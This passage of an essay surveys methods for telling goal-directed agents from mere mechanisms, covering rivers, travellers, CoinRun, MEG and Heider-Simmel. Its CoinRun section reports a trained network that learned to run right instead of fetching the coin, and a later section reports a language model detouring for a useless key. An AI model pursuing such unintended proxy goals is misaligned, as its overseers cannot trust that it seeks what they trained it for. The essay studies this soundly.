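Some systems have no obvious reward that an experimenter could spoil. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, propose a test that needs no guess about the goal. They ask only how a system turns inputs into outputs and whether its way of doing so changes. If *I* is the input, *R* the output, *t* the time and *ε* a random error, the three classes are:

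- **Class I** (reactive): *R*(*t*) = *α*(*t*) *I*(*t*) + *ε*(*t*). The system scales its input by a factor *α*, which may drift but never because of the input. Apart from the noise, anyone who knows the system can work out the input from the output.
- **Class II** (memory with a fixed rule): *R*(*t*) = *T*[*I*(*t*)] + *ε*(*t*). The transformation *T* can filter its input and depend on past inputs, but *T* itself stays the same.
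- **Class III** (a rule that changes): *R*<sub>t</sub> = *T*<sub>t</sub>[*I*<sub>t</sub>] + *ε*<sub>t</sub>, and *T*<sub>t+1</sub> = *G*(*T*<sub>t</sub>, *R*<sub>t</sub>). After each output, the adaptation rule *G* produces a new transformation from the old one and the output.

They claim that every agent belongs to Class III, but not that everything in Class III is an agent, so the classification can only show that a system isn't an agent.

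Their own example of Class III shows this, because it is a simulated circuit element. They put an ordinary memristor, a component whose resistance depends on the current that has already passed through it, in Class II. To make the Class III version, they add slow variables that adjust its sensitivity to its own recent activity. To detect the difference, they feed in a signal that speeds up from 0.1 to 10 cycles a second and estimate, in overlapping windows of about four seconds, how strongly the output follows the input. This estimate settles to a constant for the ordinary memristor but climbs after about half a minute for the modified one. Kagan and colleagues call this change adaptation and say explicitly that it doesn't amount to learning.

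A "classical on/off" thermostat is an example of Class I and a "bang-bang" thermostat is an example of Class II, although engineers normally use both names for a device that is either fully on or fully off.

The level of description might explain this. Suppose a thermostat turns the heater on at 19 degrees and off at 21. At 20 degrees, the heater is on if the room has been warming up and off if it has been cooling down. An observer who records only the temperature needs past readings to predict the heater, so the device has memory at that level of description. If the observer also records whether the heater is on, present readings are enough to predict its next state, so the device has no memory at this level.

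But this explains only part of the problem. Class I requires the input to be recoverable from the output, and even the second observer can't work out the temperature, since "heater on" fits a room at 12 degrees as well as one at 18. The device that Kagan and colleagues simulate as their Class I thermostat also switches at regular intervals regardless of its input, so it doesn't regulate anything. The double listing seems to come mostly from using the word "thermostat" loosely. It doesn't affect their conclusion about agency, because neither device reaches Class III.

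The line between Classes II and III is a bigger worry. *G* is itself fixed, so if an observer counts *T* as part of the state, a Class III system becomes Class II, much as Menace lost its adaptability on Floridi and Sanders's criteria. Kagan and colleagues themselves count the ordinary memristor's resistance as state, even though it changes with use, because the equation for the change stays the same. The modified memristor's equations also stay the same, and it differs mainly in that its extra variables change more slowly. Kagan and colleagues want agency to be a property of the system and not of the observer's frame of reference, but someone still has to decide which slow changes count as changes of rule.

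It is also doubtful that Class III is necessary for agency. Once its map is updated to show the exchanged ends of the fork, the route planner can redirect its user without changing the rule it uses to compute a route from a map. It therefore seems to belong in Class II, though it passes the test that the water failed. Kagan and colleagues could defensibly deny that the planner is an agent. They could also count the new map as a change of rule, but then a great many devices with a memory would move up a class.

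### A river that cuts its bed

The river that counted as adaptable over several centuries also fits the equations of Class III quite well. Rainfall is *I*, flow is *R*, and the shape of the bed determines *T*. Different storms can produce the same flow, so nobody can recover the input from the output.

What is more, the change has a direction. As the University of Kentucky's *The Tao of the River* explains, concentrated flow is more efficient than a thin sheet of water, so water tends to form channels. Later water tends to reuse them, erosion enlarges them, and the most efficient ones are the likeliest to last. To see how this works, suppose that a stream splits between two channels with cross-sections of 2 and 1. Each channel's share of the flow is proportional to the square of its cross-section, and each flood adds one unit of cross-section in total, divided in the same proportion as the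 flow. These figures are invented, but the pattern is typical of anything that grows with use:

| Flood | Cross-sections before the flood | Shares of the flow |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 and 1 | 80% and 20% |
| Second | 2.8 and 1.2 | 84% and 16% |
| Third | 3.64 and 1.36 | 88% and 12% |

Menace's successful moves become more likely in a similar way, but its operator adds beads only after a win or a draw. Erosion doesn't depend on any such result. A channel that carries water to a salt pan deepens just as a channel to the sea does. In this respect, a channel is more like a habit than the knowledge the rats used in the detour maze.

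The difference is clearest in new conditions. If engineers pump the river's water into another valley, it runs down the slopes there exactly as water from any other source would, unaffected by the centuries the river spent cutting its old bed. A traveller who moves to another valley still knows that bridges are often near villages and that a path along a ridge may avoid a marsh.

This comparison is a little unfair because it separates the water from the bed that holds the record, and a traveller who lost their memory on the way would keep nothing either. A fairer comparison keeps the river and its bed together and changes what lies beyond them. After the landslide imagined earlier, the deep old channel in the upper valley only carries water to the inland basin faster. Its shape does not help the river reach the sea by another route, whereas a traveller who knows the upper valley can use a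 side path they had never needed before.

The river still shows no transfer if we say it has learned to drain the land efficiently rather than to reach the sea. That description fits better, since the surviving channels are the efficient ones, but on fresh ground the sorting of channels has to start from nothing.

No new setting exactly matches an old one, so a traveller who reuses knowledge has to ignore some differences and take others into account. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) proposes that the learner's goal determines which differences matter. For someone who only wants to get to the park, all routes there are equivalent. If they also want coffee on the way, the routes that pass the café form a separate group. A hungry rat and a thirsty rat likewise divide up the same maze differently. The proposal is theoretical, but it would explain why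 transfer and goals go together, since a stone bridge in one valley and a ferry in another are equivalent only relative to a goal, such as crossing a river.

### Must a capable agent have a model of its surroundings?

The detour maze suggests that rats know what leads where. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that, under certain assumptions, anything that can reach a wide enough range of goals must have such knowledge. They define a "world model" as an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Other researchers also use the term for video generators and learned simulators (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026).

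The theorem concerns a policy that takes a goal as an input, like a traveller who can set out for any place that somebody names. Goals may consist of several steps in order, and the number of steps is the depth *n*. The agent need not be perfect. For every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success must be at least (1 − *δ*) times that of the best possible policy, where *δ* is its failure rate. Then anyone who knows the policy can calculate an estimate *P̂* with an error of at most:

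|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

The proof works by giving the agent choices between two incompatible goals. To illustrate, suppose that a ferry gets across on three days out of four, and that a traveller can aim either for "at most *k* successful crossings in 100" or for "more than *k*". A competent traveller prefers "more than" when *k* is 50 and "at most" when *k* is 90. The value of *k* at which the preference switches, somewhere near 75, reveals the probability, even if the traveller has never stated it. With *P* = 0.75 and *δ* = 0.1, the formula gives these limits on the error:

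| Depth of goals, *n* | 2 | 11 | 51 | 201 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible error | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

At depth 2, the estimate is nearly worthless, and it becomes accurate only for an agent that can handle long sequences of steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent only aims at the next state, its policy need not contain any information about the probabilities. A traveller who thinks only one step ahead, like the one who got stuck in the hollow, therefore needs no model.

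The result depends on strong assumptions. The surroundings must have a finite number of states, the agent must be able to reach each state from every other, and the probabilities of moving between states must never change. The agent must also see the whole state, have at least two actions, and choose between them without randomness. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state or act partly at random, and to less general agents.

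Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantees about them. The average error still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The theorem has two limits as a way to tell the traveller from the river. First, it shows that a system able to achieve goals must have a model, but the converse doesn't hold, since a printed map contains an excellent model and pursues no goals. Second, it doesn't apply to a river, because nobody can give a river a goal and see whether it complies. Richens and colleagues also say they have shown only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it.

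Richens and colleagues, drawing on an earlier result by Richens and Everitt, argue that coping with new surroundings takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same surroundings. The extra knowledge, they argue, includes what causes what. Suppose a bell always rings when the ferry leaves. A traveller can plan any journey in that valley without knowing whether the bell makes the ferry leave or the ferry makes the bell ring. The traveller would need to know this after moving to a valley where children ring the bell for fun.

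### The coin at the end of the level

Even a skilled learner may not have learned the goal its training seems to show. If the valley runs west to the sea, "go to the sea" and "keep going west" produce the same walk, so practice there supports both goals equally.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced this situation in a video game called CoinRun. A character starts at the left end of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers trained a neural network to play the game, rewarding it only for getting the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the network still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

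It could have been heading for the wall or simply moving right, so they made a wall that the character could pass through. The program went straight through it all 114 times that it got there. Three candidate goals that fit the training equally well predict different things in the new levels:

| Candidate goal | Training levels | Coin in the middle | Wall that lets the character through |
|---|---|---|---|
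| Get the coin | Runs to the right-hand end | Goes to the coin | Ignores the wall |
| Reach the wall | Runs to the right-hand end | Passes the coin | Stays at the wall |
| Keep moving right | Runs to the right-hand end | Passes the coin | Goes through the wall |

A second component of the network estimated how much reward to expect from each situation. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of the coin made no noticeable difference to them. The two components had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, and an observer who looked only at the estimates would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

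An agent can also succeed often at something it isn't trying to do. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a program trained in the usual way got the randomly placed coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. A baseline agent that does not seek the coin got it in 55.50 per cent, because the coin is often on the way. The trained program's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava could account for the difference of 3.63 percentage points.

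A little variety in training makes a large difference. Langosco and colleagues found that the program pursued the coin much more reliably when as few as 2 per cent of its training levels had the coin in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that training with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for a program to find them anywhere. Varied conditions help both the learner and an observer because they separate goals that otherwise lead to the same behaviour.

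It is less clear whether "keep moving right" should be called a goal. It is a direction, like "downhill", and the program's skill with obstacles might be a set of good local responses. *CoinRun* describes a level in which the standard program stays stuck, as water does in a hollow, while a program that had kept learning in the new levels, without further reward, turns back to get the coin. One such level isn't enough to answer the question, but levels in which the only way to the right begins with several steps to the left would be a good test.

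## How much evidence separates an agent from a mechanism?

A level like that would help because "get to the right-hand end" and "move right whenever possible" predict different moves in it. An observer can work out how much evidence one such move provides by treating the two descriptions as competing hypotheses.

### Forks that tell the observer something

Suppose that something comes down a valley with many forks, each with two branches. On the slope hypothesis, it takes the steepest branch. On the goal hypothesis, it takes the shortest route to the sea. Both hypotheses allow for mistakes, so each gives its own branch a probability of 0.9 and the other branch 0.1. Bayes' rule says how each observation changes the odds:

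odds after = odds before × P(branch taken | goal) / P(branch taken | slope)

At a fork where the steepest branch is also the shortest route, the ratio is 1 whether the walker takes that branch (0.9/0.9) or not (0.1/0.1), so the odds don't change. At a fork where the two hypotheses predict different branches, the ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9 if the walker takes the shortest route. That is log<sub>2</sub> 9, or about 3.17 bits of evidence, where one bit doubles the odds. Taking the steepest branch instead would divide the odds by 9.

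The table starts with an observer who thinks the goal hypothesis is a hundred times less likely than the slope hypothesis:

| What the observer sees | Evidence for a goal | Odds of goal to slope |
|---|---|---|
| 100 forks where both predict the same branch | 0 bits | 1 to 100 |
| One fork where they differ, shortest route taken | 3.17 bits | 9 to 100 |
| Three such forks | 9.51 bits | 729 to 100, about 7 to 1 |
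| Five such forks | 15.85 bits | about 590 to 1 |

Watching three well-chosen forks raises a sceptic's estimate that there is a goal to about 88 per cent, while watching a hundred ordinary ones leaves it unchanged. The kind of fork therefore matters far more than the number. The engineers created a useful fork when they exchanged the far ends of the valley.

The figure of 3.17 bits depends on the error rate. If the walker made one error in a hundred forks, each useful fork would give 6.63 bits, and with three errors in ten it would give 1.22. Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the choices are independent. Someone who follows a single marked path past all three forks has made only one choice.

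The ratio of 729 to 1 is evidence only against the steepest-slope mechanism. If all three short routes were on the left, "always keeps left" would gain just as much as the goal. A list of directions is a more serious rival because some list fits any walk. Suppose the observer doesn't know what is on the list, and the walker follows it with the same error rate. On the first visit to a fork, the list hypothesis gives each branch a probability of 0.5, so taking the shortest route favours the goal by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, or 0.85 bits. That first choice is evidence of what the list contains, so on the second visit the list hypothesis gives the same branch a probability of 0.82, and seeing it taken again adds only 0.13 bits. A third visit adds 0.02. A new fork adds 0.85 bits again, so finding the way in a new valley is much better evidence of a goal than another year of the weekly walk.

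### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned this kind of comparison into a general method. It describes a device by a rule that determines its next output from its inputs and past outputs. It describes an agent by what the agent optimises, and derives the agent's behaviour from that. Any system can be described both ways, so the method compares how well each description explains the system's behaviour.

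A falling stone is easier to describe as a device than as an agent, because saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case. The device description, "heat when it is too cold", is about as simple as the agent description, "keep the temperature near the setting". The go-playing program AlphaGo contains a network that plays well without looking ahead. Describing this network as a device takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas the agent description, "it wants to win", is very short.

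There are many possible devices and many possible goals, so Orseau and colleagues average over each class. *M*<sub>d</sub> is the average probability that the devices give to the observed behaviour, with each device weighted by its plausibility beforehand, and *M*<sub>g</sub> is the same average for the agents. If the two classes start out equally likely, then:

P(agent | behaviour) = *M*<sub>g</sub> / (*M*<sub>d</sub> + *M*<sub>g</sub>)

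Averaging over the members of a class keeps the class from being favored just because it is large. For every path there is some device that fits it, but that device is one of very many, as the right list of directions was.

They tried this on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device responds only to its own last move and to what is in the cell in front of it. That makes 24 possible situations and more than 10<sup>14</sup> fixed rules. An agent has one of four goals, one for each balloon, and usually makes a best move towards it. Here are five of their paths, with the scores converted to bits:

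| Path | Better description | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | 28 bits |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | 9.9 bits |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent | 16.6 bits |
| Heads for one balloon, then changes to another | Agent | 49 bits |
| Makes 100 random moves | Device | 3.6 bits |

In a sixth path, the triangle turned whenever it met a wall. The method classed it as a device with near certainty, even though "it wants to avoid walls" sounds like a natural description.

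The indirect 66-step path gave more evidence of a goal than the direct one. The balloon was hard to reach, so a device was unlikely to get there at all, and a longer path also has more moves on which the two descriptions can differ. Something that wanders a little is therefore not necessarily less likely to have a goal than something that takes a direct path.

The result for the path with the change of mind depends heavily on the observer's hypotheses. The scores favour an agent by 49 bits if agents may switch goals on the way, but they favour a device by about 40 bits if each agent must keep one goal throughout.

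When the moves are random, both descriptions do worse than blind guessing. Guessing among four moves takes two bits a move, or 200 bits for the whole path, whereas the devices needed about 204 bits and the agents about 208. The method still reports a 92 per cent probability of a device, because it only compares these two descriptions with each other and has no third option.

The devices in this test also detect very little of their surroundings. If the floor sloped towards the magenta balloon and the triangle slid down, it would follow the same straight path. No device in the class can detect a slope, so the triangle would count as an agent by the same 9.9 bits. A river would also count as an agent for an observer who left the slope of the ground out of the devices' inputs.

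If the remedy is to allow every device that a computer program could describe, with more weight on shorter programs, the evidence for an agent can never outweigh the evidence for a device by more than a fixed amount, however long the observer watches. One such program can take any goal and work out the best way to reach it. Adding a goal to that program gives a device that behaves exactly like an agent, and the length of the planning program sets the fixed amount. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing devices for computing time. Agents' planning would not be penalized, so everything may start to look like an agent, and they therefore propose doubling the penalty for the length of the goal's description. It is hard to see a neutral way to set these penalties. They accept this, and call the result a subjective probability that reflects what the observer knows and can compute.

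### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Another approach drops the class of devices and asks how much better an observer predicts a system by assuming a goal than by guessing at random. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, call their version maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It works in three steps:

1. Choose a possible goal and write it as a utility function *U*, which gives each outcome a score.
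2. For each average score that the system could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. These policies represent agents with the goal *U* at every level of competence.
3. Take whichever of these policies best predicts what the system does, and subtract the accuracy of random guessing.

If *π* is the system's actual policy, *π′* is one of the policies from step 2, and each decision *D* has |*D*| options, then:

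MEG<sub>*U*</sub>(*π*) = max<sub>*π′*</sub> E<sub>*π*</sub> [ Σ<sub>*D*</sub> ( log *π′*(*D* | what bears on *D*) − log (1/|*D*|) ) ]

Their example is a mouse that can tell whether some cheese is to its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. This mouse scores 0.19 using natural logarithms, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always went to the cheese would get the maximum score of 0.69, or 1 bit. A traveller who takes the branch to the sea nine times in ten scores 1 + 0.9 log<sub>2</sub> 0.9 + 0.1 log<sub>2</sub> 0.1, or about 0.53 bits for each fork.

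A score of zero means that the goal doesn't help predict the system. Something that chooses at random scores zero, and so does anything that has no influence on whether the goal comes about. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a system with a score of zero may still have a goal, because the observer may have measured the wrong thing. A system can also get a high score by consistently failing. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because doing as badly as possible is no more likely to happen by accident than doing as well as possible.

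Because the measure compares a goal with chance and not with a mechanism, a river can do very well on it. The table takes "reach the sea" as the goal. The water always takes the steeper branch, and the traveller takes the branch to the sea nine times in ten:

| Forks in the sample | Water | Traveller |
|---|---|---|
| The steeper branch always leads to the sea | 1 bit per fork | 0.53 bits per fork |
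| The steeper branch leads to the sea half the time | 0 bits | 0.53 bits per fork |

In the first valley, the water seems more goal-directed than the traveller because it never makes a mistake. In the second, the water reaches the sea no more often than it would by chance, so its score falls to zero. MEG can therefore tell the water from the traveller, but only if the sample includes forks where the slope leads away from the sea.

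The result also depends on which goals the observer allows. If "travel by the steeper branch" is allowed, the water gets its full bit per fork in both valleys. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy has the maximum score if the goal can concern the system's own actions. They avoid this by measuring goals over something else, such as where the system ends up. That rule is sensible, but the observer still decides what counts as an action and what counts as an outcome, and in the valley the slope under the walker could be either.

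They tested the measure on a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The program starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping off a cliff along the top edge, while wind sometimes blows it one square towards the cliff. They then made the goal easier by enlarging it from one square to four. The table gives the scores of the best policies, in natural logarithms, first for the goal that the researchers had set and then for the best-fitting goal that a neural network could find:

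| Squares in the goal | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal set by the researchers | 37.8 | 21.4 | 16.8 | 18.9 |
| Best goal found by search | 34.3 | 32.1 | 33.6 | 35.4 |

An easy goal gives less evidence because more policies reach it by accident, although the small rise at four squares doesn't fit this pattern. The second row stays high because the program always heads for the nearest part of the goal, so a narrower goal describes it better than the real one. With a single square, the search found a goal that scored lower than the real one. The method guarantees only a lower bound, so a low score after a search may mean that the search missed a better-scoring goal.

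When the researchers made the program move at random a tenth of the time, its score for their goal was only 2.4, but the best goal found by search still scored 26.1. The most likely explanation is that MEG models an agent as avoiding its worst mistakes, while random moves are as common at the edge of a cliff as anywhere else. An agent whose mistakes follow a different pattern can therefore lose most of its score while still pursuing the same goal.

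A theorem in the same paper is about confusing ends with means. If every effect of the traveller's choices on whether they reach the sea passes through one village, the traveller must score at least as high for reaching the village as for reaching the sea. So an observer can find evidence of a goal before the traveller reaches the coast. But evidence gathered before the traveller reaches the village cannot show that the sea is what the traveller wants.

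### Searching, failing and being distracted

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* describes cases where the measure gives odd results. If there is no cheese in the grid, a mouse that searches hard for cheese gets the same score of zero as one that doesn't care. Behavioural accounts had the same difficulty with the chemists' missing element. If a black hole pulls the mouse in whichever way it runs, all its moves are equally good, so they give no evidence about its goals, like those of the traveller on the raft in the gorge. Zero is a fair measure of the evidence in both cases, so these examples count more against the name "goal-directedness" than against the calculation.

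The question is harder when two agents are reasoning about each other. Two mice compete for one piece of cheese, and each can see what the other does. If one moves away, it may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. To tell which, the other mouse has to model its rival, who is modelling it in turn, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out. MEG assumes a single agent whose surroundings don't reason about it, such as a walker in an empty valley. That assumption doesn't hold for a smuggler who knows that somebody is watching.

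Failure is also hard to interpret, because a system can fail from not trying or from not being able. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates the two by testing what a language model can do on small subtasks, then measuring how fully it uses those abilities in a larger task. For example, a model that can take measurements may take many to get an accurate estimate, or may settle for a poor one. By this standard, a slow walker who uses all their strength to reach the sea is more goal-directed than a strong one who dawdles. The measure requires someone to specify a task, so it is better suited to systems that take instructions than to natural processes such as rivers.

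Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, compared a model's moves with the best possible ones instead of calculating MEG. They gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a maze and asked it to reach a goal square, one move at a time. The model made more mistakes in larger and more obstructed mazes. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This is evidence against the model favouring one direction, as the network in the coin game did.

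Tests with a useless key were more revealing. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of its attempts, and three quarters of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. In another maze, two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of attempts. An agent that cared only about the goal square would have no reason to prefer that route, so "reach the goal" and "collect whatever usually helps" lead to different predictions here. The model reached the goal in most of these attempts too, so an observer who recorded only arrivals would have missed the key's influence.

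Arghal and colleagues also trained other programs to extract a rough map of the maze from the model's internal activity. The map gave approximate positions for the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. Such evidence could help with the traveller who has an old map, because an observer could ask whether a wrong turn was the right choice given what the traveller believed.

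### Any behaviour fits some goal

All these methods assume that the observer starts with a reasonable list of possible goals. Without one, almost any goal is consistent with a system's behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell discussed this problem in their 2000 work on inferring goals from behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that the problem is worse if the agent may be irrational.

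They split an agent into a reward function *R*, which represents what it wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and all its biases. A pair fits the observed policy *π* if *p*(*R*) = *π*. For any policy and any reward whatever, some planner makes the pair fit. At least four pairs fit a traveller who usually takes good routes to the sea:

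| What the traveller wants | How the traveller plans |
|---|---|
| To reach the sea | Well, with some ordinary human mistakes |
| To stay away from the sea | As if they wanted the opposite |
| To do exactly what they do at each fork | By taking the most rewarding next step |
| Nothing | By walking this way whatever they want |

Most people would pick the first pair and call the others needlessly strange, but Armstrong and Mindermann find that simplicity, the natural defence of that choice, does not favour the first pair. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

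Any pair that fits contains enough information to work out the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The third and fourth pairs need hardly anything beyond the policy, so they are among the simplest. The second pair is the first with two minus signs added, so it is about as complex. The first pair is probably more complex than the third and fourth, because it has to specify which of the traveller's choices were mistakes. For instance, people offer more for goods after seeing an irrelevant number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy includes what people offered, but not how much of the offer was due to bias.

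The claim about the first pair has been argued for but not proved, and all of these comparisons assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible pair is the shortest. Still, the case against simplicity is strong, and it applies to the calculation with forks, which avoided the problem only by assuming that a traveller who wants to reach the sea goes wrong one time in ten. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because the assumptions define what counts as acting sensibly on a want. They think people share many of these assumptions, which would explain why people often agree about what others want.

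The result seems to weaken claims about what the traveller wants more than the claim that the traveller differs from the river. "Wants to do exactly this at each fork" is a short description only if there is a short way to work out what "this" is. At a fork nobody has seen the traveller reach, the shortest way is presumably to ask which branch leads to the sea. The strange pairs can therefore match the sensible pair's predictions only by including its account of where the traveller is going.

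### What changing the valley recovers

Some of this ambiguity disappears if the observer can change the surroundings. Armstrong and Mindermann report that Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh (2016) distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. The first remains whatever the observer does, because doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the best policy unchanged. It is harmless because the order of preference also stays the same. The second comes from the setting, as with "go to the sea" and "keep going west" in the valley that runs west. An observer could tell these goals apart by seeing the best policy under every possible arrangement of which actions lead where.

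Nobody can try every arrangement, but a few may be enough if the list of possible goals is short. Identifying one of eight equally likely goals takes log<sub>2</sub> 8 = 3 bits. A two-way fork gives at most one bit, so the observer needs at least three forks even if the traveller never makes a mistake. Each fork should divide the remaining goals as evenly as possible. If the left branch is best for all eight goals, the traveller's choice doesn't help the observer tell them apart.

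Arghal and colleagues list the conditions under which such experiments could, in principle, identify a goal. The system must see everything relevant, choose the best action for its goal, and keep exactly the same goal in new surroundings, and the experimenter must be free to design those surroundings. They think these conditions are unlikely to hold for agents built from language models. The conditions hardly hold for travellers either, so the observer can usually only estimate how probable a goal is.

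Changing the valley cannot distinguish the first two pairs in the table. A traveller who wants to avoid the sea, but always plans as if they wanted to reach it, makes the same choices in every valley as a sensible traveller who does want to reach it. Interventions can show which outcome the behaviour is organised around, but we must assume something about how the traveller plans to conclude that they want that outcome rather than want to avoid it.

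MacDermott and colleagues suggest that scoring a system under interventions might separate true goals from ones that happen to fit, but they leave this to later work. The second row of the table for water and traveller is a small example, in which half the forks broke the link between slope and sea and only the traveller's score persisted. The causal test in *Discovering Agents* starts from interventions, but it gives a yes or no answer, while MEG gives an amount.

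### Reading a system's states as beliefs

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, assume that the observer already knows how the system works inside. Instead of comparing predictions, they ask whether the system's internal states can be consistently interpreted as beliefs that it updates correctly and acts on as well as possible. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which a decision-maker must act without seeing the full state of the world.

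The reading assigns each internal state a belief, meaning a set of probabilities for the possible states of some world outside. It must pass two tests:

- If the system moves from state *m* to state *m′* after an input, the belief assigned to *m′* must be the one that Bayes' rule gives when it starts from the belief assigned to *m* and takes in that input.
- The output in each state must be the best action, given the belief and the goal.

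Suppose a machine at a fork contains only a counter *n*, which starts at 0. Passers-by tell it which branch leads to the sea, and each is right nine times in ten, independently of the others. The counter goes up by one for "left" and down by one for "right", and the machine sends travellers left if *n* is above zero and right if it is below. We can read the state *n* as odds of 9<sup>*n*</sup> to 1 that the left branch leads to the sea, so the belief is 90 per cent at *n* = 1 and 81/82, or about 98.8 per cent, at *n* = 2. Each report of "left" should multiply the odds by 9, and adding one to the counter does that. The machine also always picks the likelier branch, so it passes both tests. A counter that went back to zero after every report would fail the first test under this reading.

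Whether a reading is consistent depends only on the machine, not on its real surroundings. If all the passers-by are liars, the machine's beliefs are false, but it still updates them correctly. A traveller with an old map can therefore pass this test despite failing the causal one. Oddly, a machine with no outputs can also be read as influencing the world it has beliefs about, though its "actions" exist only in the interpretation. But the requirement is strict enough to exclude systems that follow Bayes' rule only roughly, as most travellers presumably do.

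McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, applied a similar idea to outward behaviour. Their observer knows the system's whole policy and looks for an imagined environment and a success signal for which that policy gives the best chance of succeeding at least once. The environment stands for what the system believes and the signal for what it wants. They proved that every system has such an interpretation, though it may be trivial.

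In a trivial environment, where a system succeeds whatever it does, every policy is equally good, so a rock, a river and a traveller all act optimally.

Someone could try to exclude such readings by requiring that the system's policy be the only optimal one. McGregor and colleagues show that exactly the deterministic systems meet this requirement. A system that follows a fixed rule, such as "take the steepest branch", meets it because its goal can be defined as doing what it does at every step, and no other policy achieves that goal. A system that sometimes chooses at random fails, because mixing two actions can be optimal only if either action alone would do equally well. McGregor and colleagues note an exception for agents with limited memory. The requirement therefore wrongly admits an idealised river that always takes the steepest branch and excludes a traveller who tosses a coin between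 two equally good roads.

They don't regard this as a defeat, because they aim to describe what it means to treat a system as if it were an agent, and they leave open whether real agents need something more. They also specify how an attributed belief has to change over time. After each step, the system must update on what it has sensed and on the assumption that it has not yet succeeded, even if it has, because its later actions can only matter if it has not. For example, a traveller in thick fog who cannot tell whether they have already touched the sea should keep walking as if they had not.

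Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, object that such accounts are descriptive, because they start with a system that already regulates itself successfully and do not explain how it came to do so. The accounts also cannot help an observer tell the traveller from the river if every system passes, because passing is then not evidence of anything. The observer has to go back to asking what each reading predicts. An observer who reads the river as having a goal that comes about whatever the water does can predict nothing from that reading. If the goal is instead to take the steepest way down, the observer can predict only what "water runs downhill" already predicted.

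## How much do people need to see before they attribute a goal?

People decide within seconds that something is trying to get somewhere, usually without calculations like these and often from very few observables. Psychologists have tried to find out how few are enough.

### Two triangles, a disc and a door

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) used a stop-motion film of cardboard shapes, about two and a half minutes long. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. They showed the film twice to 34 undergraduate women and asked them to write down what happened.

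Only one of the 34 women described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" towards the end. The other 33 described living things, usually people but in two cases birds, and 19 women told a connected story. In a typical story, two men fight over a woman, who hides in a room until one of them lets her out.

A second group of 36 was told to treat the shapes as people. Half said two men were fighting over a woman, and 35 of the 36 called the large triangle aggressive or something similar. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one of the questions was why the two triangles fought. Nobody had suggested people or fights to the first group.

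The viewers relied heavily on how the movements related to one another. They always saw the shapes as moving the door, never the reverse, presumably because the shapes also moved by themselves and the door did not. When two shapes moved in file, the one behind could be chasing or following. Heider and Simmel compare a dog running behind a rabbit, which looks like a chase, with a small rabbit running behind a big one, which doesn't. The disc's path into the rectangle was also not enough to show a motive. The triangles were fighting outside at the time, and 11 of the 14 women in the first group who gave a cause said that the disc was hiding or running for shelter.

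A third group of 44 saw the film backwards. All but two still described human actions, but their stories varied much more. Reversing the film also changed which shape seemed to hit the other, since the shape that moves first and stops on contact looks like the attacker.

The viewers had quite a lot of information, which Heider and Simmel had arranged for them by planning the film as a series of scenes, described in words such as "fight" and "chases". The cardboard shapes had no goals, but the people moving them did, and the viewers partly recovered what those people meant to show. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* points out that many later researchers have kept using the original film, which makes it harder to know how far the results depend on this one set of movements.

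### A single dot

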